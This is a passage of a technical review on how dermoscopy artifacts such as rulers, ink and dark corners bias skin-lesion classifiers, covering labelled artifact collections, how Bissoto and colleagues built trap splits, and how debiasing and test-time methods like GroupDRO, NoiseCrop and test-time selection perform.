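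One likely reason for the falls is that rulers and pens differ between clinics, and the detectors learned what ISIC's look like. They may also have learned shortcuts. If some ISIC clinics photograph most lesions with a ruler, a detector can score well by recognising those clinics' typical colours or lighting, even when a box covers the ruler. This would not help on the Atlas, and part of the high AUC on covered ISIC images would then come from recognising clinics rather than artifacts. Inferred labels could have the same problem, since detectors like these produced them.

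Bissoto and colleagues call the networks' ability to identify artifacts concerning, but this ability does not show that a diagnostic network uses artifacts. Each detector was trained specifically to find its artifact. A diagnostic network is trained only to make the right diagnosis, so it may not learn to detect rulers if they barely help.

Bissoto and colleagues' comparison of similar images suggests that the categories a network uses need not match the labels, though it is only an illustration. The network trained on full images appeared to respond to oval outlines in general, which dark corners, gel bubbles, ink or the border of a large lesion can all produce. It did not seem to separate images with dark corners or ink from those without.

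Testing whether a network uses an artifact requires changing the artifact and seeing whether the diagnosis changes. Mikołajczyk and colleagues did this by pasting rulers, hair and frames into about 7,500 test images. Averaged over five different rulers, adding a ruler switched 76 predictions from malignant to benign and only 5 from benign to malignant. One would expect the opposite, because rulers were more common beside malignant lesions in the images they had labelled. The pasted rulers may have hidden part of some lesions, or the network may react to particular kinds of ruler, since the number of switches varied widely among the five. The correlation between an artifact and the diagnosis is therefore a poor guide to how a given network responds to the artifact.

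### Other labelled collections

Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei labelled ink and rulers in 35,574 images. For ink, they filtered the images by colour, checked the results by eye, and searched the remaining images for marks the filter had missed. The filter failed on rulers because hairs have similar colours, so they labelled rulers entirely by hand. They found both artifacts quick and easy to identify, even for untrained people, which fits the high kappa for rulers.

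The dark-corner collection from Manchester Metropolitan University has 10,250 images, half of them melanomas. Of these, 6,126 have no dark corners. The researchers sorted the other 4,124 by the size of the dark area, so the labels show both whether an image has dark corners and how large they are.

Mikołajczyk and colleagues labelled 2,000 real images, half malignant and half benign, and 4,000 synthetic images generated by networks trained to imitate real ones. One person with over four years' experience of ISIC images did the labelling. On a small subsample, the average kappa between annotators was above 0.70.

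Other groups have made masks, which mark the artifact's pixels and so preserve its position and size. *A skin lesion hair mask dataset with fine-grained annotations* (Hossain, 2023) marks the hairs in 500 ISIC 2018 images, chosen to cover different patterns of hair. Several independent annotators checked the quality, according to the accompanying data paper. Wegley and colleagues made the largest set of masks, for the 2019 competition. They drew the masks for ink and dark corners by hand and had reviewers audit them. For hair and rulers they used ChimeraNet, a network built to outline both, and corrected its output by hand where needed. Hair and rulers share a mask in the published files, so a user who wants only the rulers has to separate them.

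| Collection | Artifacts | Images | Kind of label | Quality checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bissoto and colleagues | All seven | 3,466 | Yes or no | None reported |
| Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei | Ink, rulers | 35,574 | Yes or no | Manual check of the colour filter's results for ink |
| *Dermoscopic Dark Corner Artifacts Removal* | Dark corners | 10,250 | Presence and size group | Size measured with masks |
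| Mikołajczyk and colleagues | Hair, frames, rulers, other | 2,000 real, 4,000 synthetic | Yes or no, with three types of hair | Mean kappa above 0.70 on a small subsample |
| Hossain | Hair | 500 | Masks | Several independent annotators |
| Gómez-Martínez and colleagues | All seven | 20,211 | Yes or no | Two people reviewed cases where detectors disagreed; kappa 0.88 |
| Wegley and colleagues | Dark corners (9,187), rulers (3,445), ink (621), hair | 25,331 | Masks | Three reviewers for ink, two for dark corners |

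The last two collections both cover the 2019 competition, but their ruler counts differ. Gómez-Martínez and colleagues found rulers in 20.3% of 19,000 images, or about 3,860, while Wegley and colleagues found them in only 3,445 of 25,331. A rule that counts a single tick as a ruler will find more rulers, and ChimeraNet may have missed some.

The weak correlations for rulers and hair in the ISIC 2018 subset also hold in other collections. Mikołajczyk and colleagues found rulers in 287 of 1,000 malignant images and 211 of 1,000 benign ones, which gives a phi of 0.09. For hair, phi is −0.08 if each image counts under only one type of hair. Bissoto and colleagues' figures for the ISIC 2018 subset were 0.10 for rulers and −0.08 for hair.

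Mikołajczyk and colleagues found frames in 251 of the malignant images but only 57 of the benign ones, with a phi of 0.27. Their frame category includes white rings and black rectangular edges as well as dark corners. In the synthetic images, the association was stronger, with a phi of 0.34 or 0.36 depending on the type of generator, and no benign image had a large black frame.

The Manchester researchers started from an ISIC collection with equal numbers of melanomas and other lesions. In it, 2,062 melanomas but only 569 other lesions had dark corners, so they had to add 1,493 non-melanomas with dark corners to balance the test set. Their counts imply that the original collection had 4,905 images of each kind, so 42% of the melanomas and 12% of the other lesions had dark corners. The phi between dark corners and melanoma was 0.34, about four times the figure in the ISIC 2018 subset. In the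 original collection, a predictor that uses only the presence of dark corners has an AUC of 0.65, almost as high as the rough estimate for all seven artifacts together in the ISIC 2018 subset.

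## How is a trap split built?

Bissoto and colleagues built their 2020 trap splits by dividing the 2,594 images of the ISIC 2018 subset into training and test sets so that most artifacts would be more common with one diagnosis in training and with the other in testing. They did not alter any images or add new ones. In the first of these splits, a ruler appears in 81% of the malignant training images but only 31% of the benign ones. In the test set, it appears in 8% of the malignant images and 86% of the benign ones.

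### Earlier biased datasets

Researchers can test whether a classifier relies on misleading clues by collecting new test images without them. For ObjectNet, a test set of 50,000 photographs of everyday objects, people took the pictures in their own homes, with random backgrounds and viewpoints. Many of the best networks scored about 40 percentage points lower on these than on the usual test images. Bissoto and colleagues cite this example but note that diagnosed medical images are far more expensive to collect, so researchers in their field must look for other methods.

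Another option is to deliberately bias the training and test images in opposite directions. Bissoto and colleagues cite three computer-vision studies that did this, including *Learning Not to Learn* (Kim and colleagues, 2019), which introduced a method for making a network unlearn known biases such as colour, gender and age. Suppose a collection of faces has mostly young women and older men in training, and mostly older women and young men in testing. A classifier that learned to tell women from men by age will get most of the test faces wrong. Bissoto and colleagues chose the name "trap set" because biased classifiers fall into the trap.

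Bissoto, Barata and colleagues (2023) illustrate a trap split with birds in their slides for *Test-Time Selection for Robust Skin Lesion Analysis*. In training, land birds appear on land and water birds on water, and in testing the backgrounds are swapped. The example comes from the Waterbirds dataset, but the real Waterbirds test is milder. According to the counts in *SWORDBENCH* (Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026), 95% of the birds of each kind have the matching background in training, and 50% do in testing. A classifier that uses only the background would therefore score at chance on Waterbirds but get nearly every bird wrong on a fully reversed test.

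Pfau, Young and colleagues (2019), in *Global Saliency*, had already controlled an artifact in skin images, though only in training. Their 12,563 images were ordinary clinical photographs, and about two-thirds showed ink marking a biopsy site. Ink appeared in 76% of the images of actinic keratosis, 58% of the melanomas and 48% of the nevi. To break this link, they made two more training sets in which ink was equally common with every diagnosis. One contained only the 8,319 images with ink. The other added half as many images without ink for each diagnosis, so that two-thirds of the images had ink. Based on the reported percentages, some diagnoses seem to have had too few images without ink for this. For basal cell carcinoma, 74% of the images had ink, so the second set required another 37% without ink, but only 26% had none. They presumably repeated some images or left some out.

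Removing the link made almost no difference to the scores on ordinary images. The average AUC on the validation images was 0.757 for the network trained on the original set, 0.746 for the one trained on the balanced set and 0.753 for the one trained only on images with ink. Bissoto and colleagues expected the same problem with dermoscopy images. They argue in their 2023 slides that the natural correlations between artifacts and diagnosis are too mild for making a classifier robust to artifacts to change its scores much. They therefore had to strengthen the correlations.

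### How the images were sorted

The 2020 paper describes the resulting correlations but does not state the rule for assigning images to the training and test sets. The slides for the 2020 talk add only that the splits "maximize artifact bias on train and opposite bias on test".

Two later papers give slightly more detail. *Even Small Correlation and Diversity Shifts Pose Dataset-Bias Issues* (Bissoto, Barata and colleagues, 2023) describes an optimisation that separates the training and test images as far as possible by their artifacts. For example, one aim is to put most malignant lesions with dark corners into training and most benign ones with dark corners into testing. The *Test-Time Selection* paper mentions a "solver", meaning a program that searches for the best assignment. Neither paper gives the formula that the solver maximises or the constraints it must satisfy.

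The procedure below would produce a trap split. It is only an illustration and may differ from what the team did.

1. Choose a direction for each artifact. For example, rulers should go with malignant lesions in training, and hair with benign ones.
2. Score each image. It gets a point for every artifact that should go with malignant lesions and loses a point for every artifact that should go with benign ones. An image with a ruler and no hair has 1 point, an image with both has 0, and an image with only hair has −1.
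3. Send the 70% of malignant images with the most points to training and the other 30% to testing.
4. Do the opposite with the benign images: the 70% with the fewest points go to training.

This simple sorting is optimal in one sense. For artifact *j*, let *m* and *b* be the shares of malignant and benign images that contain it, as before, and let *s* be +1 or −1 depending on the direction chosen in step 1. The procedure makes the following sum as large as possible:

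$$\sum_j s_j\Big[\big(m_j^{\text{train}}-b_j^{\text{train}}\big)-\big(m_j^{\text{test}}-b_j^{\text{test}}\big)\Big]$$

Because the number of images of each diagnosis in training and testing is fixed, each image adds to or subtracts from the sum in proportion to its points, regardless of where the other images go. No search is therefore needed. A solver becomes useful when there are further requirements, such as that every artifact should reverse or that none should dominate.

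Reversing the correlations between artifacts and diagnosis is harder with seven artifacts than with one, because one lesion can have artifacts that require different placements. A malignant lesion with both a ruler and hair belongs in the training set because of the ruler but in the test set because of the hair, so either placement weakens the trap for one of the two artifacts.

### Rulers in the first trap split

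The 2020 experiments used five trap splits. Zaigrajew and colleagues found that the five overlap and are about equally biased, and used only the first to compare methods for removing a concept from a network's internal representation. The first split has 1,822 training images and 772 test images, which together make up the full 2,594. A subset of 259 training images is used for validation, that is, to choose between versions of a network during training. Zaigrajew and colleagues also list how many malignant and benign images contain each artifact.

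Their list gives counts and rounded percentages but not the total for each diagnosis, so we have to estimate the totals from those figures. In training, 295 malignant images have a ruler, which is 81% of the malignant images, so the total is between 362 and 366. The figures for the other artifacts narrow this range. Totals of 366 malignant and 1,456 benign images in training, and 154 and 618 in testing, reproduce all but two of the listed percentages, and those two are off by one percentage point. The true totals may differ by an image or two, which would not noticeably change the results below.

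With these totals, we can see how the split divided the images with and without rulers. The last column gives the number of images expected in the test set under a random split.

| | All images | Training | Testing | Testing, if random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malignant, with ruler | 308 | 295 | 13 | 92 |
| Malignant, no ruler | 212 | 71 | 141 | 63 |
| Benign, with ruler | 975 | 446 | 529 | 290 |
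| Benign, no ruler | 1,099 | 1,010 | 89 | 327 |

Only 4% of the malignant images with rulers are in the test set, compared with 67% of those without. Among the benign images, 54% of those with rulers are in the test set, compared with only 8% of those without. About 20% of the images are malignant in both the training and test sets, probably because the solver was required to keep that proportion the same.

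Putting the training counts into the formula for phi gives

$$\phi_{\text{train}} = \frac{295 \times 1010 - 446 \times 71}{\sqrt{741 \times 1081 \times 366 \times 1456}} \approx +0.41$$

and the test counts give

$$\phi_{\text{test}} = \frac{13 \times 89 - 529 \times 141}{\sqrt{542 \times 230 \times 154 \times 618}} \approx -0.67$$

Bissoto and colleagues list the same two values in their 2020 slides. The counts for all 2,594 images give a phi of 0.10, which also agrees with the slides. The choice of images alone can therefore turn a weak positive correlation in the whole collection into a moderate positive one in training and a strong negative one in testing.

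Now consider a classifier that knows only one rule, "ruler means malignant". As shown earlier, its AUC is ½ + (*m* − *b*)/2:

$$\text{AUC}_{\text{train}} = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.806 - 0.306) \approx 0.75$$

$$\text{AUC}_{\text{test}} = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.084 - 0.856) \approx 0.11$$

The same rule has an AUC of 0.56 on the whole collection, and it would score about the same in both training and testing on a random split. On the trap split, it looks useful in training but ranks most of the test images in the wrong order.

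The solver could have completely reversed the correlation between rulers and malignancy if rulers had been the only artifact. The test set needs 154 malignant and 618 benign images, and the collection has 212 malignant images without a ruler and 975 benign images with one. Filling the test set from only these two groups would have given a phi of −1 and an AUC of 0. The solver probably didn't do this because it also had to reverse the correlations for six other artifacts.

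The training correlation, by contrast, could not have gone much higher. Even if the solver sent 618 benign images with rulers to the test set, 357 would remain in training, along with at least 58 malignant images without rulers, and phi in training would be about 0.50. The reversed correlation in testing can be stronger than the one in training because the test set is smaller, so the solver can choose its images more selectively.

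### The other six artifacts

The slides list the correlations for all seven artifacts:

| Artifact | All images | Trap training | Trap testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark corners | 0.08 | 0.30 | −0.39 |
| Hair | −0.08 | −0.26 | 0.34 |
| Gel border | −0.10 | 0.12 | −0.51 |
| Gel bubbles | 0.01 | −0.18 | 0.47 |
| Ruler | 0.10 | 0.41 | −0.67 |
| Ink | −0.07 | 0.21 | −0.42 |
| Patches | −0.13 | −0.11 | −0.16 |

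The trap correlations calculated from Zaigrajew and colleagues' counts are the same to within 0.01, so the two sources evidently describe the same split or nearly identical ones.

Bissoto and colleagues describe the training correlations as amplified. This is true of dark corners, hair and rulers, whose correlations with the diagnosis keep their natural sign and become three to four times as strong. Gel bubbles had practically no correlation to amplify. The description is wrong for ink and gel borders, which are slightly more common with benign lesions in the whole collection but more common with malignant ones in trap training. A classifier that learns from this split to associate ink with melanoma has learned an association that doesn't hold in the whole collection. The test is still valid, because it only needs the training and test correlations to differ.

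The correlation between patches and diagnosis does not reverse at all between training and testing, probably because only 2 of the 187 images with patches are malignant. To make patches go with malignant lesions in either part, the solver would have to put every benign image with a patch in the other part, and even then the correlation would depend on those two images. Instead, the training set has both malignant images with patches and 111 of the benign ones, and the test set has the other 74 benign ones. "Patch means benign" is therefore a good rule in both parts, so the split cannot be used to detect a classifier that relies on it.

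Zaigrajew and colleagues also list an eighth label, "vasc", which is not among the seven artifacts in the 2020 paper and presumably marks visible blood vessels. Its correlation with malignancy hardly changes, with a phi of 0.13 in training and 0.18 in testing. If the solver ignored this label, as seems likely, the label serves as an accidental control, and sorting by the seven artifacts did not reverse every other feature's correlation with malignancy.

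A classifier that combines several artifacts will do worse in the test than one that uses only rulers. As a simple example, give an image a point for each artifact that goes with malignant lesions in training (dark corners, gel borders, rulers and ink) and take one away for each that goes with benign lesions (hair, gel bubbles and patches). The average number of points follows directly from the counts:

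| | Malignant | Benign |
|---|---|---|
| Training | +1.07 | −0.63 |
| Testing | −1.44 | +1.85 |

Malignant images average 1.7 points more than benign ones in the training set but 3.3 points fewer in the test set, even though patches still help the classifier there.

### A trap with adjustable strength

The 2020 splits have only one strength, which is extreme. A real clinic is unlikely to have rulers beside 86% of its benign lesions and 8% of its malignant ones after training images showed the opposite. In 2022, Bissoto and colleagues therefore added a bias factor that runs from 0 for a random split to 1 for the full trap.

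They also used the larger 2019 ISIC competition set. The task was to separate melanoma from benign lesions, so they removed basal cell and squamous cell carcinomas, which are cancers but not melanomas. They counted nevi, benign keratoses, dermatofibromas (small firm growths), vascular lesions and actinic keratoses as benign. The resulting set has 12,360 images for training, 2,060 for validation and 6,182 for testing. The trap split for these images depends on inferred labels, so if the detector misses a ruler, the solver treats the image as having none.

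The bias factor works image by image. As Bissoto and colleagues explain in the *Test-Time Selection* paper, it sets the probability that an image goes where the solver wants it. Otherwise the image goes to training or testing at random. Call the factor *f*, and suppose that a random assignment sends 30% of images to the test set. Then

$$P(\text{test} \mid \text{solver chose test}) = f + 0.3(1-f)$$

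$$P(\text{test} \mid \text{solver chose training}) = 0.3(1-f)$$

At a factor of 0.5, these probabilities are 65% and 15%. About 65% of the images in the resulting test set are then ones that the solver assigned to testing, and the other 35% are ones that it assigned to training.

The paper lists the correlations at three settings. At factor 0 the split is random, so the training and testing correlations are almost the same (0.142 and 0.162 for rulers, for example), and the table therefore gives only the training value.

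| Artifact | Factor 0 | Factor 0.5, training | Factor 0.5, testing | Factor 1, training | Factor 1, testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark corners | 0.119 | 0.233 | −0.129 | 0.36 | −0.438 |
| Hair | −0.104 | −0.185 | 0.083 | −0.282 | 0.296 |
| Gel border | 0.000 | 0.083 | −0.156 | 0.178 | −0.35 |
| Gel bubbles | 0.055 | 0.052 | 0.038 | 0.056 | 0.049 |
| Ruler | 0.142 | 0.246 | −0.074 | 0.352 | −0.335 |
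| Ink | 0.023 | 0.048 | −0.025 | 0.096 | −0.113 |
| Patches | −0.138 | −0.110 | −0.217 | −0.062 | −0.319 |

At factor 1, dark corners, hair, gel borders, rulers and ink have opposite signs in training and testing, but the other two artifacts, gel bubbles and patches, do not.

The correlation for gel bubbles stays near 0.05 at every setting, as if the solver had not used their labels, although bubbles had one of the strongest reversals in the 2020 paper. The inferred bubble labels are probably the least reliable of the seven, since the bubble detector had the lowest AUC on full ISIC images. But unreliable labels alone would not stop a solver from sorting images by them. The objective may have changed between the two papers, or separating images by bubbles may have conflicted with separating them by the other artifacts.

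The correlation for patches moves in the same direction as the one for rulers, rising from −0.138 to −0.062 in training and falling to −0.319 in testing. But it starts too far below zero to become positive in training. The result is the reverse of a trap, because "patch means benign" is a weak rule in training and a much better one in testing, so a classifier that learns it benefits from it in the test.

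Rulers and ink also reverse less strongly than in 2020. The test correlation is −0.335 instead of −0.67 for rulers, and −0.113 instead of −0.42 for ink. Dark corners replace rulers as the artifact with the strongest reversal. Scores on the 2022 and 2020 splits are therefore not directly comparable, even at factor 1.

### What the bias factor changes

A split at factor 0.5 is an equal mixture of the random split and the full trap, so its correlations should lie about halfway between theirs. For rulers in training, the midpoint of 0.142 and 0.352 is 0.247, and the paper lists 0.246. In testing, the midpoint of 0.162 and −0.335 is −0.087, and the paper lists −0.074. Dark corners, hair and gel borders fit about as well, so we can estimate the correlations at settings that the paper does not list.

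The most useful of these is the setting at which an artifact tells a classifier nothing about the test images. For rulers, this is where the test correlation crosses zero:

$$f = \frac{0.162}{0.162 + 0.335} \approx 0.33$$

The same calculation gives a factor of about 0.24 for dark corners, whose test correlation at factor 0 is 0.135, and about 0.27 for hair, whose correlation is −0.112. So near a factor of 0.3, the three artifacts with the strongest natural correlations apart from patches are roughly neutral in the test, much like the backgrounds in Waterbirds. The split begins to work as a trap only above that factor, because at lower factors the artifacts still help a classifier that uses them.

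Bissoto and colleagues tested their classifiers at factors of 0, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 and 1. At factor 0, using artifacts should still raise a classifier's score, as on any random split, and at 0.3 it should make little difference. The team acknowledges in *Test-Time Selection* that intermediate factors are an imperfect measure of reliance on artifacts, but considers them worth testing because real biases may not be as exaggerated as those at factor 1.

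The factor also controls the validation images. *Even Small Correlation and Diversity Shifts Pose Dataset-Bias Issues* notes that the validation images have the same strengthened correlations as the training images. In the first 2020 split, for example, 88% of the malignant validation images have a ruler, compared with 33% of the benign ones. Choosing the version of a network that does best in validation therefore tends to favour one that uses artifacts. Bissoto and colleagues accepted this in 2022, arguing that nobody can build a perfectly unbiased validation set without knowing all the biases in advance.

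*Even Small Correlation and Diversity Shifts Pose Dataset-Bias Issues* acknowledges another drawback of sorting real images. Changing the factor also changes which images are in the training and test sets. If a classifier scores lower at 0.9 than at 0.5, the cause could be the stronger correlations, or the lesions in the 0.9 test set could be harder to diagnose.

To avoid this, the team also ran experiments with an artificial artifact. They added a coloured square to the edge of every training image, covering about 8% of the image, and varied how often each colour went with each diagnosis. At a setting of 70, for example, 70% of the images in one class have a blue square and 30% have a red one, and the other class has the reverse. They could then test on images with the same colours in the same or a different pattern, with new colours, or with no squares. Only the squares change between these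 tests, so any difference in the scores must come from the squares.

Unlike a ruler, a coloured square never lies across the lesion, looks much the same in every image, and isn't there because a doctor chose to put it there. Trap splits keep the artifacts as they occur in real photographs, along with whatever else distinguishes the images that contain them.

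## How do classifiers perform on trap splits, and does debiasing help?

Classifiers trained the standard way, by minimising the average error over all training images, do badly on trap splits. Their published AUCs range from 0.36 to 0.58, although one of these networks reached 0.86 on random splits. Debiasing methods, which aim to make a classifier rely less on artifacts, usually raise these scores, but many only bring the classifier back to about chance. The highest scores, around 0.75, come from hiding or muting the background of the test images, which works even on networks that had standard training.

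### How far standard training falls

In 2020, Bissoto and colleagues tested Inception-v4 and the smaller ResNet-18 on their five trap splits of the ISIC 2018 subset. In 2022, Bissoto and colleagues tested ResNet-50, a deeper relative of ResNet-18, on the larger splits made from the 2019 competition images. *Discover and Cure* (Wu, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023) also used ResNet-50, but on the 2020 splits. The table gives the scores at full trap strength.

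| Study | Images | Network | AUC, standard training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bissoto and colleagues, 2020 | ISIC 2018 subset | Inception-v4 | 0.526 |
| Bissoto and colleagues, 2020 | ISIC 2018 subset | ResNet-18 | 0.447 |
| Bissoto and colleagues, 2022 | 2019 competition | ResNet-50 | 0.58 |
| Wu and colleagues, 2023 | ISIC 2018 subset | ResNet-50 | 0.364 |

These networks had learned a good deal, even though their AUC on the trap splits was near 0.5. The 2020 networks did very well on their training and validation images, and Inception-v4 had reached 0.863 on random splits of the same 2,594 images, but what they had learned stopped working when the correlations reversed.

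The scores below 0.5 are the clearest evidence of this. The AUC of a classifier that guesses at random has a standard error of about 0.026 on a test set of 154 malignant and 618 benign images, so chance can't explain an AUC of 0.364. As in the earlier five-image example, the network must be using a clue that now points to the wrong diagnosis.

But the networks don't rely on artifacts alone. On the first 2020 split, the rule "ruler means malignant" has an AUC of 0.11, and a rule that combines several artifacts would do even worse. All the networks in the table did much better, so they must also have used evidence that still predicted the diagnosis in the test set, presumably from the lesions.

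The collapse doesn't show which artifact is responsible. Sorting images by their artifacts also sorts them to some extent by clinic and camera, so a network could have relied on traces of the clinic or camera instead. The scores also don't measure how much a classifier trained on an ordinary collection relies on rulers, because a trap split makes rulers a far better clue in training than they normally are.

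The only safe comparison is between a debiased network and an untreated one of the same kind in the same study, because scores from different papers also reflect differences in data and testing. The 2022 splits have about seven times as many training images as the 2020 ones and, for rulers and ink, a weaker reversal. Even on the 2020 splits, untreated networks range from 0.364 to 0.526, a gap as large as most of the gains from debiasing. Bissoto and colleagues also average each prediction over 50 randomly altered copies of the test image, which can raise a score by itself.

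### Unlearning the artifacts

The first debiasing method Bissoto and colleagues tried was Learning Not to Learn, adapted from Kim and colleagues. It splits the network into early layers, called the feature extractor, that turn the image into a list of numbers, and later layers that use those numbers to make the diagnosis. Seven small additional classifiers, one for each artifact, use the same numbers to predict the artifact labels.

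For the first 100 passes through the training images, the network learns only to diagnose. In the next 100, the seven artifact classifiers learn as well, but the feature extractor receives their feedback with the sign reversed and multiplied by 0.3. Each step then changes the extractor's weights θ roughly as follows:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\left(\nabla_\theta L_{\text{diagnosis}} - 0.3\sum_{j=1}^{7}\nabla_\theta L_{j}\right)$$

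Here *η* is the step size, *L*<sub>diagnosis</sub> is the error in diagnosing the lesion, and *L<sub>j</sub>* is the error in predicting artifact *j*. The minus sign inside the brackets pushes the extractor towards features that make the artifacts harder to predict, while the artifact classifiers are still trained to predict them.

The 2020 paper compares this method with standard training and with the average backgrounds described earlier, which hide everything around the lesion in both training and test images.

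| Method | ResNet-18 | Inception-v4 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 0.447 | 0.526 | – |
| Learning Not to Learn | 0.514 | – | 0.545 |
| Average backgrounds | 0.624 | 0.558 | – |

Learning Not to Learn raised ResNet-18's score by 0.067. The method's highest score, 0.545, came with ResNet-152, a much deeper network. The team did not test ResNet-152 with standard training, and the only untreated network of comparable size, Inception-v4 (0.526), has a different design, so the results don't show whether the method helped ResNet-152.

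Even the gain for ResNet-18 is ambiguous. When a score starts below 0.5, anything that damages the network tends to raise it towards 0.5, because a network that retains no useful information scores at chance. The treated network's AUC of 0.514 is what we would expect from such damage. However, its score on the Atlas also rose, which suggests that the method did more than destroy information.

One likely reason for the weak results is that the method can't easily separate artifacts from diagnosis when the two are correlated. In the training part of the first split, 81% of malignant images and 31% of benign ones have a ruler. Using only the diagnosis, an artifact classifier could correctly predict whether a ruler is present in 72% of the images, compared with 59% for always predicting "no ruler". Features that indicate malignancy therefore help the artifact classifier predict rulers, so the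 reversed feedback discourages those features too. Bissoto and colleagues also suspect that artifacts and diagnosis are entangled in this way.

They tried training on the larger 2019 competition set with inferred labels, using deeper artifact classifiers, and attaching these classifiers later in ResNet-152, but none of these changes helped.

### Replacing the background

Average backgrounds raised ResNet-18's score by 0.177, more than twice as much as Learning Not to Learn did. The gain for Inception-v4 was only 0.032, and the paper does not explain the difference.

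Bissoto and colleagues nevertheless reasonably present these scores as evidence that changing the background isn't enough. Inception-v4 with average backgrounds scored 0.815 on random splits but only 0.558 on the trap splits. Hair, gel bubbles and some rulers lie across the lesion, where a new background can't remove them. Sorting the images by artifact may also have sorted the lesions by size or position, which remain visible on an average background. The team concluded that it would be better to separate artifacts from diagnosis within the network's features.

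### Protecting the worst-served environment

Standard training minimises the average error over all *n* training images:

$$R_{\text{average}}(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(x_i, y_i;\theta)$$

where ℓ is the error on image *x<sub>i</sub>* with diagnosis *y<sub>i</sub>*. In 2022, Bissoto and colleagues tried GroupDRO (group distributionally robust optimisation), which divides the training images into environments and minimises the average error in whichever environment currently has the highest:

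$$R_{\text{worst}}(\theta) = \max_{e}\ \frac{1}{n_e}\sum_{i \in e}\ell(x_i, y_i;\theta)$$

where *n<sub>e</sub>* is the number of images in environment *e*.

The ruler counts from the first 2020 split show why this could help. Suppose one classifier follows the rule "ruler means malignant", while another uses only the lesion and misclassifies 30% of images in every environment.

| Environment | Training images | Errors, ruler rule | Errors, lesion classifier |
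|---|---|---|---|
| Malignant, with ruler | 295 | 0% | 30% |
| Malignant, no ruler | 71 | 100% | 30% |
| Benign, with ruler | 446 | 100% | 30% |
| Benign, no ruler | 1,010 | 0% | 30% |
| **All images** | 1,822 | 28% | 30% |
| **Worst environment** | | 100% | 30% |

Standard training selects the ruler rule because it makes slightly fewer errors overall than the lesion classifier. But the ruler rule gets every image wrong in two of the four environments, so GroupDRO selects the lesion classifier instead.

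Bissoto and colleagues used all seven artifacts instead of just rulers. Seven yes-or-no labels allow 128 combinations, or 256 environments when each combination is divided by diagnosis. Over 90 of these environments contained at least one training image. For example, one might contain benign lesions with only dark corners, and another might contain malignant lesions with dark corners and a ruler.

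This method raised ResNet-50's AUC at a bias factor of 1 from 0.58 to 0.68. At low bias factors, GroupDRO scored below standard training, as expected, since artifacts are still useful clues in those tests.

The team also tried representation self-challenging, which needs no artifact labels. At each training step, it finds the features that contribute most to the current prediction and sets them to zero, so the network must learn from the others. The AUC was 0.59, practically the same as with standard training. The method cannot distinguish dominant features that come from an artifact from those that come from the lesion. When images contain several artifacts, suppressing the features of one may also just lead the network to rely on another.

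Bissoto and colleagues write that methods without environments, including Learning Not to Learn, failed to improve on standard training. But they compare Learning Not to Learn's 2020 score of 0.54, for ResNet-152 on the ISIC 2018 subset, with the 2022 baseline of 0.58 for a different network on different images. In the only matched comparison, ResNet-18 improved.

### Hiding the background only in the test

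The most informative experiment in the 2022 paper changes nothing about training. In a procedure called NoiseCrop, Bissoto and colleagues alter only the test images:

1. They take an outline of the lesion, drawn by hand where one exists and by another network where it doesn't, and fill in any dents so that it covers the whole lesion.
2. They replace every pixel outside the outline with random colours.
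3. They crop and enlarge the image until the lesion fills as much of the frame as possible without distorting its shape.

The last step removes most of the information about the lesion's size and position, which the average backgrounds had left in place.

| Training | Original test images | NoiseCrop test images |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.58 | above 0.72 |
| GroupDRO | 0.68 | 0.74 |

NoiseCrop raises the standard network's score by more than 0.14. The network's weights are the same in both tests, so it must already have learned lesion features useful for diagnosis. On the original images, the artifacts influenced its predictions more than those features did.

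For example, suppose a network adds 1 point to its score for a suspicious lesion and 1.5 points for a ruler. In the trap test, a melanoma without a ruler gets 1 point and a mole with a ruler gets 1.5, so the network ranks them in the wrong order. If we hide the ruler, the mole's score drops to 0 and the order is correct, although the network hasn't learned anything new.

The result is hard to explain any other way. Some artifacts, such as hairs across the lesion, remain in the NoiseCrop images, but the correlation between hair and diagnosis is reversed in the test, so hair should lower the score. The random colours should lower it too, since they weren't in the training images. So 0.72 is probably an underestimate of how much the network has learned about the lesions.

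The result also contradicts the claim in Bissoto and colleagues' 2023 paper on test-time selection that traditionally trained models on the hardest splits do not learn robust features and "rely entirely on biases". A network that relied entirely on biases could not reach 0.727, the score that the same paper reports for NoiseCrop.

GroupDRO adds 0.10 on the original images but almost nothing once NoiseCrop hides the background. NoiseCrop with standard training scores 0.727 ± 0.031 in the 2023 paper, so the full pipeline's 0.74 may not be a real improvement. At this level of bias, nearly all the benefit comes from NoiseCrop, although Bissoto and colleagues conclude that both remedies are necessary.

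NoiseCrop lowers scores when the bias is low. Bissoto and colleagues think this loss may be illusory, because a classifier that uses artifacts has an unfair advantage in those tests. But NoiseCrop also removes the healthy skin around the lesion and hides the lesion's size, both of which may be real medical evidence. The trap splits can't separate the effect of losing this evidence from the effect of losing artifacts.

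### Muting features with a few marked points

NoiseCrop needs an outline of every lesion. Outlines take time to draw, and experts often disagree on them. The 2023 method, test-time selection, needs only a few points. Someone marks positive points on the lesion and an equal number of negative points on the background or the artifacts. The method then finds the parts of the network that respond more strongly to the lesion and turns off the others.

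The network's last feature layer consists of many channels, each of which is a map of how strongly one learned feature responds at each place in the image. For channel *c*, let *P<sub>c</sub>* be the sum of its responses at the positive points and *N<sub>c</sub>* the sum at the negative points. Its score is

$$S_c = \alpha P_c - (1-\alpha)N_c$$

where α sets the balance between the two. With α = 0.4, a channel with *P* = 8 and *N* = 2 scores 2.0, and one with *P* = 5 and *N* = 6 scores −1.6. The method keeps the top 10% of channels, sets the rest to zero, and passes the result to the final classifier. It chooses the channels separately for each image and leaves the network's weights alone.

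Bissoto and colleagues tested it on five splits of the 2019 competition images at a bias factor of 1. All rows below start from networks with standard training.

| Method | Points or pixels marked | α | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | – | – | 0.584 |
| T3A | – | – | 0.567 |
| Tent | – | – | 0.541 |
| NoiseCrop | 50,176 (full outline) | – | 0.727 |
| Selection, lesion and background points | 2 | 0.4 | 0.682 |
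| Selection, lesion and background points | 10 | 0.4 | 0.716 |
| Selection, lesion and background points | 40 | 0.4 | 0.733 |
| Selection, lesion and background points | 100 | 0.4 | 0.739 |
| Selection, lesion and artifact points | 2 | 0.4 | 0.696 |
| Selection, lesion and artifact points | 40 | 0.4 | 0.733 |
| Selection, lesion and artifact points | 2 | 0.2 | 0.722 |
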